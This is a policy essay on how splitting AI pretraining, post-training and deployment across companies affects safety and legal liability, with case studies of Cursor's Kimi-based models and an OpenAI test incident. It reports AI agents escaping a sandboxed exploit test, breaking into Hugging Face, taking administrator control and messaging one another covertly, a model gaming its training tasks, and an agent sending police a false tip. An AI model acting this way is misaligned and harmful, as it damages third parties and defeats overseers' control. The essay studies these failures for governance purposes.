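# Separate companies for pretraining, post-training and deployment: who answers for the harm

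## How a model is made and which companies make each part

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time. A developer trains it on a very large body of data, trains it further so that it behaves usefully, and then builds it into a product such as a chatbot or a coding tool. The largest AI companies do all of this themselves. Many others rent or download a model that someone else has trained and develop it further, so several companies may have helped make the system a person uses. Economists use the term vertical separation when different companies carry out successive stages of production. This separation matters for safety because each stage offers its own chances to prevent harm, and for the law because an injured person needs to know whom to sue.

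### The stages and their safeguards

Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text and code. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Much of the model's knowledge, including dangerous knowledge, comes from this stage. The company that runs it, the pretrainer, can leave material on pathogens or cyberattacks out of the data, guard the data against tampering, and test the model before anyone else uses it. Downstream companies, those nearer to the user, cannot filter that data afterwards and usually cannot see it, because developers that publish a model's weights seldom publish its training data.

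Post-training covers all later training that shapes how the model behaves. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the standard order as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades its attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this stage to teach a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, or to ask before it deletes files. A badly chosen scoring rule can also teach bad habits. Whoever trains the model next can change any of these behaviours, on purpose or by accident, and experiments have found that further training can easily remove refusals.

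The deployer, the company that puts the model into a product, adds the last layer of controls: standing instructions, limits on the tools the model may use, filters on inputs and outputs, and staff who suspend abusive accounts. These measures don't change the model itself, and they work only while the deployer, or the cloud company that runs the model for it, keeps them in place. Only these companies see how people use the system.

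When one company runs every stage, its staff can in principle trace a strange answer in the product back to the training that caused it. When different companies run the stages, the pretrainer holds the data, the modifier (whoever trains another company's model further) holds the scoring rules, and the deployer holds the logs. None has to share its records with the others unless a contract or law requires it.

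### From one company to a chain of strangers

How much a pretrainer can still do about a model depends mainly on where the weights are.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What the pretrainer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| One company does everything | That company | Monitor all use, refuse any customer, change or withdraw the model |
| A customer uses a fine-tuning API | The pretrainer | Screen the customer's data, monitor use, close the account, withdraw the tuned model |
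| A customer trains from early checkpoints on the pretrainer's cloud | Normally the pretrainer's cloud | Choose its customers and end their access; monitor as far as the contract allows |
| A stranger downloads open weights | Anyone | Set licence terms and sue over a breach; no monitoring and no recall |
| The law forbids common ownership | Depends on how the pretrainer sells | Whatever contracts and the law leave it; no control through ownership |

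A fine-tuning API is a paid service through which a customer trains a model that stays on its owner's computers. The owner can run its own tests on the result before letting the customer use it, and can shut it off within minutes. But the owner often doesn't know the customer's business well, and so doesn't have a good idea of what could go wrong there.

Amazon goes further with Nova Forge, a subscription service built around Nova, its own family of models. According to *Amazon Nova Forge*, a customer guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, subscribers can get new Nova models before general release, as well as checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, from every phase of a model's development. They can also mix their own data with data that Amazon has curated at every stage of training. This helps keep the model from forgetting basic skills such as reasoning, which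 is a risk when it trains only on one company's narrow data. Customers can also run reinforcement learning with reward functions in their own environment, so they decide what behaviour earns a high score.

A checkpoint from before post-training has not yet had the training that produces refusals, so a customer who starts there has to do that training or release the model without it. Amazon supplies a Responsible AI Toolkit for aligning the model with Amazon's guidelines during training, along with runtime controls that moderate its responses in use. The guide presents both as tools customers can use and does not make them a condition of the service, though Amazon's contracts may require more. Amazon does control access, since customers have to request a subscription and work through its SageMaker service, and Amazon can presumably end either. It is less clear whether Amazon knows what a customer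 is rewarding the model for, given where the reward functions are located.

A pretrainer has much less control over a model once it publishes the weights. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026). One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. The downloaded weights run without anything further from Alibaba, and Alibaba cannot switch them off. In an April 2026 letter to an American software company, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) wrote that nobody can readily recall capabilities after an open-weight release. In a report issued with the Select Committee that November, the House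 Committee on Homeland Security (2026) added that a company can rename a downloaded model and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. The pretrainer may then not know which companies are using its model, and users may not know who pretrained it. A deployer that wants to drop a model may also need time to do so. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, though most of its other uses could switch almost at once.

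The licence is the only control the pretrainer has left. It can require credit or forbid certain uses, and the House Committee on Homeland Security notes that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. These terms give the pretrainer some leverage over firms that want to stay on good terms with it, but very little over anyone else.

Structural separation is a legal rule that forbids one company to own two successive stages. Legislators have imposed versions of it on railways, electricity, telecoms and banking, but so far it is only an idea for AI. The rule would restrict ownership without determining where the weights are kept. A pretrainer barred from owning a chatbot business might still host its model and rent out access, which would let it monitor use. Or it might publish the weights and lose the ability to track them. For safety, the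 choice between hosting and publishing probably matters more than the ban on ownership.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor is a programming tool made by Anysphere, a San Francisco company, and had more than a million daily users according to the April letter. On 19 March 2026 Anysphere released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software over many steps on its own. In its announcement, Anysphere described "continued pre-training of a base model" followed by reinforcement learning. A base model is a model that another company uses as the starting point for its own training. Anysphere did not name the one it used.

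Within hours, a developer who posts as Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy on a local machine and found that the model's internal identifier pointed to Kimi K2.5, VentureBeat reported. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company backed by Alibaba, had released that model's weights in January. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

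Moonshot did not object. Its public reply, which Willison (2026) reproduces, congratulated Cursor and explained that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. So at least three companies were involved, including a host that few users would have known by name. A user on Cursor's own forum, in the thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, quoted the one special term in Kimi's licence, which requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display Kimi's name prominently. VentureBeat thought that Cursor might not have met this requirement at first, though the partnership may have had its own terms. The requirement covers credit, not testing or monitoring.

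The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model, Kimi K2.5, and describes how much Cursor changed it. Cursor continued pretraining the 1.04-trillion-parameter model on mostly code, first with sequences of 32,000 tokens and then 256,000. It then briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks and trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, updating all of its parameters. Fireworks ran the copies of the model that attempted the tasks during reinforcement learning. On CursorBench, a test that Cursor draws from its engineers' real work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repair in several programming languages. Cursor measured 65.1 for Kimi K2.5 and 73.7 for Composer 2, though Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5.

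According to the report, Cursor chose Kimi for its efficiency and its results on tests of coding knowledge, tracking a program's state, and predicting Cursor's own code. None of these tests measures safety, though Cursor may well have run others that do. In April, the House committees asked Cursor for every security audit, red-team exercise and backdoor search that anyone had carried out on the Chinese models in its products, and for the reasons if there were none. A red-team exercise is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, and a backdoor is harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. Any tests Moonshot ran before release were on Kimi, before most of the training that produced Composer 2.

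This later training can create problems of its own. In May Cursor released a successor, Composer 2.5, on the same Kimi checkpoint, and this time named the base openly. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model learned to get round its training tasks. When asked to rebuild a deleted feature, it found a leftover cache file, worked out the format and recovered a deleted function signature from it. In another case it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these tricks with its own monitoring tools. Moonshot could not have found them, because it neither designed nor saw the training that produced them.

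Cursor's product began on an unrelated company's base model, but within eight months it had moved a good way towards a single owner for every stage, though no law required this. In April SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports, and Constantin dates the completed purchase to August. By May Cursor was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the group's AI business. Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI launched in July, was the first model it trained with Cursor, according to Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. In November the House committees reported that Anysphere planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models but had not decided to do so or set a timetable.

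### Why the boundary between the stages moves

Robinson put the base model's share of the computing behind Composer 2 at about a quarter, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). That would mean Cursor used about three times as much computing on its own training as had gone into Kimi. For Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) gives Cursor's own share as 85%, or between five and six times the base model's. AI Insight Log's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reads a chart from Cursor as dividing the other 15% equally between Kimi K2.5 and the older Kimi K2, on which K2.5 was built. All these figures come from Cursor, and reports differ on what the Composer 2 figure measures. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported it in March as a quarter of the *pretraining*, not of all the computing.

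Such proportions would have been unusual a few years earlier. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as a period of ever-larger pretraining, which OpenAI scaled up a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and the years since as a turn towards heavy reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI industry, still judged that laboratories generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. By February 2026 Scale AI, which helps Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models, was working mostly on reinforcement learning, according to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*. OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and SemiAnalysis attributes 18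 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training alone. If a separate company had pretrained GPT-4o, its model would have become several generations of much more capable products without that company doing any further work on it or necessarily knowing what the products could do.

The line between pretraining and post-training is also blurring from the pretraining side. Nova Forge lets customers start work on a model before its pretraining has finished, Cursor uses "continued pretraining" to modify a model that another company pretrained, and *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* examines how early in pretraining reinforcement learning could usefully begin. A statute that put duties on "whoever pretrained the model" would have applied to Moonshot for Composer 2, though Moonshot did only a quarter of the computing, while one that put them on whoever did most of the computing would have applied to Cursor.

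Shares of compute are a rough guide to responsibility, although European guidance relies on them, with a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute for treating a company that modifies a model as a provider in its own right. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that final training runs made up a small part of research and development spending on compute at three companies, so counting only final runs leaves out most of the experiments behind a model. Compute also doesn't show where an ability came from. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model pick more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, a dangerous skill in a model like Composer 2 would come largely from its pretraining. However, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that both the average attempt and the best of several attempts improved during training, which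 suggests that the model became able to find new solutions. Although this evidence comes from one training run, on coding tasks, measured by the company that did the training, it is enough to cast doubt on any rule that credits every capability to the pretrainer.

### Who might have to pay

Suppose a coding agent from such a chain wipes a hospital's patient records. If the hospital sues for negligence, it has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The pretrainer will say it had never heard of the product, the modifier that it relied on a well-known base, and the deployer that it bought a model others had tested. Under strict liability, a company has to pay for harm it caused even if it was careful, but the hospital would still have to show which company caused the harm.

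Joint and several liability helps with that difficulty. It lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several responsible parties, which can then try to collect the others' shares. The company that is richest and easiest to reach tends to bear the loss, since some of the others may be judgment-proof, meaning that a victim can't in practice collect damages from them. These can include a small start-up with too little money, an anonymous person who uploads altered weights, or a foreign developer with no assets where the victim can sue. The MIT licence, which Moonshot adapted for Kimi, complicates recovery a little further because it supplies software "as is" and disclaims its authors' liability. A modifier that accepts those terms may find it hard to recover a loss from the original developer, while the hospital, which never agreed to them, has more room to dispute the disclaimer.

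Much of the case for liability is that companies which expect to pay damages after harm occurs will take care to prevent it. Someone has to check the base model for hidden flaws, test it again after each round of further training, tell the next company which safeguards the model depends on, watch how people use the product, and be able to withdraw it. A company that does everything has nobody else to leave these jobs to, but when several companies share the work, each can believe, sometimes with good reason, that another has done them. Some of these duties could then go undone, with nobody paying for the harm that follows.

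## The arguments for and against separating the stages by law

Cursor and Moonshot chose to divide the work of making a model. Some American legal scholars, economists and campaigners want the law to force divisions in the AI industry, mostly to protect competition. Their proposals also matter for safety, because they would change which company controls a model and which sees how people use it.

### The competition case

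*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing. A cloud company that also builds models can favour itself by charging rival developers more or serving them last. As a precedent for structural separation, the paper cites the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. A railway with no freight of its own has no reason to delay other companies' freight.

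They most clearly recommend separating the cloud from everything above it. Amazon would then have to choose between its cloud business and its Nova models. Nova Forge, which combines the two, could not continue in its present form.

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation to a rule of equal treatment partly because it is easier to enforce. A regulator only has to check whether a company owns the forbidden business. To enforce equal treatment, it has to audit prices and service, or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to accuse a supplier they depend on. But a cloud company that owns no models can still overcharge a customer or turn one away, so they would also add open-access rules. They suggest extending these rules to foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) so that application developers could "tweak those models to develop new products".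 This would create more modifiers, but it wouldn't stop pretrainers from doing their own post-training.

They also propose public options, meaning government services that compete with private ones. A public cloud could rent computing to researchers and start-ups at a regulated price, and public datasets could help new developers train models. They doubt that open-weight models would be enough on their own, since most developers would still have to run them on computers owned by the same few companies.

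Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, suggest that the market may settle with one or a few leading developers and many other companies fine-tuning or deploying their models. Training a leading model costs a great deal, while serving one more user costs very little, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can supply all of it more cheaply than several could. Vipra and Korinek would regulate the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for price, safety and equal access, and would watch for attempts to extend their power into applications.

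Korinek and Vipra see safety arguments for and against a concentrated market. If much of the economy relies on one model, a single flaw can do damage everywhere at once. But competition may push companies to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, so a developer with few rivals may take more account of the risks it creates. Their later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), still treats vertical integration as one of two main concerns for competition, and discusses how a concentrated market could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power.

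The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, offers the widest set of bans in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. The options include keeping cloud companies out of foundation models, making large technology companies sell their cloud businesses, keeping model companies out of other AI-related markets, and barring chip designers from investing in AI developers.

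### AI Neutrality and the Windsurf cut-off

A milder proposal, from *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026, Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator), would leave ownership unchanged but require a company that sells access to its model to treat similar customers alike and not favour its own products. The idea comes from net neutrality, the rule that a broadband company may not favour some internet traffic over the rest.

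Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI coding agent. They say its users worked by default with a version of Anthropic's Claude that Windsurf had fine-tuned. In April 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor, began talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and on 5 May the press reported a deal. Less than a month later Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off direct access to Claude 3 Sonnet models. An Anthropic spokesperson said it was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships", and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI's purchase never closed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained.

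Neither of the reasons Anthropic gave concerned safety. But ending a customer's access is also one of the strongest safety controls a pretrainer has, so a neutrality law has to stop a pretrainer from cutting off a rival while still letting it cut off a dangerous customer.

Ramzanali and Rajan's sample statute forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in price, speed, reliability and access to new versions. It also bans favouring affiliates when computing is scarce, charging customers for switching models, and using a customer's confidential business information to compete with it. Providers could still refuse to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries or named on certain government lists. Ramzanali and Rajan also propose an exception for misuse that creates fraud or security risks, but the sample text misstates it. The ​clause reads that nothing in the law *requires* a provider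 to protect against malicious or illegal activity, but they presumably meant that nothing *prevents* it from doing so.

A legislature could fix that wording easily. A harder problem would be a customer that is careless but breaks no law, such as one that fine-tunes away a model's refusals or connects an untested agent to hospital records. The provider could argue that this customer isn't "similarly situated" to careful ones, but it might have to persuade a regulator or a court, and if it wasn't sure of winning, it might keep serving the customer. A provider could also claim safety as an excuse for cutting off a competitor, so the regulator would need enough technical knowledge to distinguish real safety concerns from false ones.

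A provider can also harm a customer without cutting it off. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a provider that sells access while running a competing application, and focuses on harm through worse service rather than higher prices. A provider could also give worse service to a customer it considered unsafe, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or competition.

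### Where each proposal draws the line

| Proposal | What it would separate | Could one company still pretrain and post-train a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Cloud computing from models and applications | Yes, on somebody else's cloud |
| AI Now Institute, cloud options | Cloud companies from foundation models, or large technology companies from their cloud businesses | Yes, if it does not also own a cloud business |
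| AI Now Institute, model option | Foundation-model companies from other AI-related markets | Yes, unless regulators treated fine-tuning as another market |
| AI Now Institute, chip option | Chip designers from ownership stakes in AI developers | Yes |
| Vipra and Korinek | Nothing by a fixed rule; utility-style regulation and scrutiny of vertical integration | Yes |
| Ramzanali and Rajan | Nothing; equal treatment of customers who use a model | Yes |

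None of these proposals clearly divides pretraining from post-training. The concern behind them is companies that compete with their own customers, and most of those customers build applications or rent computing. The division between models and applications probably matters most for safety, because the company that can retrain the model could lose access to records of what users do, unless it still hosted the model and the contract let it see those records.

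### More places to slow down

In AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, Heninger separates pretraining from later training for the sake of safety. He imagines an industry in which one company makes the chips, a second writes operating systems, a third collects training data, a fourth trains base models and a fifth fine-tunes them. If any of the five became frightened by what the systems could do, it could hold back its part of the work, and the others would have no competitor to turn to. Heninger does not think any single company could stop development completely, since there are several ways to make progress, but each could make it harder. If one company did everything, the outcome would depend on whether that company was cautious.

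The argument requires a monopoly at every level, as Heninger makes clear. Suppose, as an invented example, that each company independently has a 20% chance of holding back. A single company that does everything then holds back 20% of the time. In a chain of five monopolies, the chance that at least one holds back is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If each level instead has three interchangeable companies, it becomes a bottleneck only when all three hold back, which happens 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8%. The chance of a bottleneck somewhere in the chain is then only about 4%. That is still better than three integrated companies racing one another, which would all hold back just 0.8% of the time. But real companies don't decide independently, because they read the same news and face similar pressure from investors, so a long chain is less useful than these figures suggest.

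Heninger and the competition scholars both oppose vertical integration, but they want different industries. The scholars want more companies at each level where possible, and many of their rules are meant to let customers switch. Heninger wants switching to be impossible. Windsurf, which could switch, lost some frustrated users after Anthropic's decision but stayed in business and, by the time Ramzanali and Rajan wrote, offered more than 20 models, including Anthropic's. Open weights weaken Heninger's argument further, because a pretrainer that becomes alarmed after publishing a model can withhold only the next one.

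A company also has to know that something is wrong before it can refuse to go along with it. Moonshot did not see the training that taught Composer 2.5 to get round its tasks, so it had no chance to object. A longer chain lets more companies refuse, but each may know less about when it should.

### The case against forced separation

Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, finds little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage. Partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI let large technology platforms supply money and computing while specialist developers build models and applications, which is what each does best. They also make it easier for new developers to enter a very expensive business. Developers usually work with more than one platform, which makes it harder for any platform to shut out rivals. Barnett also points out that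 leading technology companies can lose their position quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared.

The market for models gives this last point some support. According to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by Ramzanali and Rajan, OpenAI's share of spending on model access fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 40%. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies can still hurt companies that depend on the current leader, and Windsurf is a fair example.

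Barnett defends cooperation between separate companies, so this argument counts against compulsion more than it supports common ownership. It concerns the relationship between platforms and the developers of models and applications, and would apply equally to an industry in which companies chose to split pretraining from post-training. A merger between developer and deployer also has mixed economic effects. In the economic model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a merger encourages more work on adapting the foundation model by removing the licence fee between the two companies, but it ties the deployer to that model even when a newcomer's would be easier to adapt. This would presumably also make it harder for the deployer to drop a model that turned out to be unsafe.

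The safety argument for integration is that a company that can trace a fault to its own training can also stop the model and change how it trains the next one, without anyone's permission. AT&T once defended its control of the American telephone network on similar grounds. An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how well this worked at one of the most integrated AI companies.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

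In July 2026 OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. AI agents had to find and exploit security flaws inside isolated computing environments, with some safeguards turned off to show the models' full ability. Agents looking for answers to the test escaped onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

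OpenAI had trained the models, designed the testing environment and kept the logs, but Hugging Face discovered the break-in first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system of unknown origin. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity. On 20 July they linked it to the break-in, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

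Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its agent was responsible. By the time OpenAI alerted Hugging Face, it had already called the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. According to the dates in OpenAI's own report, the source of the intrusion was discovered nine days after it began.

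*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They closed that route and tightened access, but the leaders handling the incident did not understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

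Despite common ownership, what one team knew in May had not reached the people who needed it in July, and OpenAI had not applied its products' safeguards to its research. OpenAI later ran its product's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, on records of the incident, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also estimates that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both findings benefit from hindsight, but they suggest OpenAI had the ability to catch the problem and hadn't applied it in the right place.

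Running every stage itself helped OpenAI much more once it knew what had happened. It began stopping the tests almost at once, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. Its researchers then reviewed the training records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the research model more likely to do the same in July. The researchers also found 198 tasks, out of ExploitGym's 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI is now adding material about unauthorised access and destructive actions to its pretraining data and changing what it rewards in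 reinforcement learning. Whether these changes work will become clear only with later models. A deployer that rented the model could have stopped using it, but could not have examined the training run or altered the pretraining data.

Separation probably would not have prevented the break-in. The trouble began in reinforcement learning and testing, before anyone had deployed the research model, so a ban on owning applications would not have affected it. Separating pretraining from post-training would probably have left a similar team running the same test, with the pretrainer knowing even less about it. A separately owned cloud company might have noticed the strange traffic if its contract had allowed it to look.

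Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was on its own systems. That is a good reason to have someone outside the developer watching, but the law could require this without breaking up any company. Hugging Face's investigation also shows why it helps to have more than one supplier. When its staff asked commercially hosted models to analyse the attack, safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers.

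### What each side has to show about safety

A rule that brings ten more companies into the market for coding agents may give customers lower prices and new products without making the models safer. It may also make safety harder to ensure, because each company would have to test the model again after training it. Supporters of open access would need to show that these companies do the testing, and that competition does not push them to test less and release sooner. Supporters of structural separation would need to show that the separated companies still exchange the records needed to trace a fault. Evidence for Heninger's argument would be cases in which a supplier refused to continue for safety reasons and its customers could not simply find another.

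Defenders of integration need to show that companies use the control they have. One useful measure is the time between the first warning and the decision to stop. At OpenAI, nearly eight weeks passed between late May, when an internal team saw agents reaching the internet, and 20 July. That is slow, but without similar figures for faults that crossed from one company to another, nobody can say whether separate companies would have been slower. Another useful measure is how often a company's own monitors find a serious fault before outsiders do.

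A contract could provide some of the same control. A pretrainer could insist on access to a modifier's training records and the right to stop a training run, and the modifier could insist on being told about flaws in the base model. If companies agreed to such terms and kept to them, common ownership would add much less. Barnett's account of efficient partnerships would be a stronger answer on safety if the partners' contracts turned out to cover these duties as well as money and computing.

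## Should the pretrainer answer for the harm, or the modifier and deployer?

Contracts can divide these duties among the companies, but liability law decides who pays the person who gets hurt. One view is that the pretrainer should pay because it made the model capable of the harm. Another is that whoever changed or used the model should pay because they turned that capability into an injury. Many lawyers would split the liability, but it helps to consider each view separately first because each would lead different companies to take precautions.

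### The case for making the pretrainer pay

A model usually learns chemistry, or how to break into a network, from data the pretrainer chose rather than from the customer-service records a modifier adds. The pretrainer has probably also tested the model more than anyone else, and its staff know which tests went badly. It alone decides whether to publish the weights, which affects every later user. It tends to have more money than the companies that build on its work. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says frontier laboratories are often in the best position to bear the main responsibility. Lior adds that companies hosting or deploying a model may owe a share when their own choices contribute to the harm.

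A pretrainer can't easily claim that it never expected anyone to change its model, because people download open weights largely to change them. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) points out that publishing a model irreversibly gives the world all of its capabilities, including any that malicious fine-tuning might bring out.

Ramakrishnan nevertheless argues against strict liability for pretrainers. In one example, a developer gives a university its model weights, and the university carelessly fine-tunes them into a tool for diagnosing rare diseases. The tool then misdiagnoses a patient. The university may well owe damages, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make the developer pay too, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. A developer that had to pay regardless might stop supplying models for such useful work.

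The example is more favorable to the developer than most open releases would be, because the developer knew its customer, a reputable institution that could probably pay for its own mistakes. A pretrainer that lets anyone download its weights has no such reason to trust the people who modify them. It can be fairly sure that some of several thousand modifiers will be careless, even though it can't tell which.

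Insurance is a weak point in that reply. Motor insurers have long records, while a general-purpose model can go wrong in more settings than anyone can list. Ramakrishnan notes that concerns about insurance have also made courts reluctant to hold the maker of a sound component strictly liable when another manufacturer builds it into a defective product. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock-market listing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Solove (2026), in *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King*, quotes this passage and finds it outrageous that the law lets a company go ahead on such terms. If the company doesn't bear a risk that nobody can insure, the public does. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, supports the doctrine because it would move that risk back to the companies hoping to make fortunes from AI.

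Strict liability may also make models less useful. A pretrainer would pay for all the harm its model caused but receive only part of the benefit, because much of it goes to customers and to people who never deal with the company. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer for self-harm, it might train the model to refuse far more of these questions than it should. Before legislation protected vaccine makers, fear of liability probably drove some of them out of the market.

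One reply is that a business should close if its profits can't cover the damage it does, as an English court said of dangerous machines in 1880. The economist Steven Shavell proposes charging companies for the harm they cause and subsidising them for the wider benefits. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the developer handles the medicine question, because each refusal would still save it money. To change that, the government would have to reward particular answers to particular questions, which seems well beyond what it could manage.

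### The ultrahazardous-activity argument

American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully, which they call ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI is one of them. The standard comparison is blasting with dynamite. Building a tunnel may require it, but debris sometimes lands where nobody expected, so the blasting company pays for the damage however careful it was.

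Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wrote in late July 2026, while news of the OpenAI break-ins was still coming out. Developers themselves say that models are quickly getting better at attacking computer systems and that no safeguard stops every misuse. That leaves a serious risk that reasonable care can't remove. Porcaro also thinks strict liability would simplify trials, because judges and juries would not have to work through the latest research to decide what reasonable care required. State legislatures could adopt the rule without waiting for Congress, since tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is mostly state law.

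However, the proposal would not cover every pretrainer. It would make the model's hosting provider and user jointly and severally liable, and OpenAI was both in July. A company that only publishes a model's weights is neither, so to hold it liable, a court would have to extend the argument from running a dangerous model to releasing one. According to Ramakrishnan, courts generally apply the doctrine to people who use dangerous items, not to those who sell them, so a gun shop isn't strictly liable for a shooting. Porcaro also concedes that the doctrine traditionally covers physical injury and property damage, while many AI incidents involve stolen data or money.

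Some scholars had made similar arguments earlier. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) proposed treating AI as abnormally dangerous because its makers admit they don't know what it can do. Around the end of September 2026, several senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In early October Anthropic revealed that one of its research agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Days later Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026) linked the growing interest in strict liability to such incidents and to AI companies' own warnings. Practising lawyers took up the question too. Hawthorne's *Tort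 Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asked whether negligence is an adequate basis for these cases if reasonable care can't remove the risk.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in August that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, which is harder while there is no agreed standard for reasonable AI safety practice.

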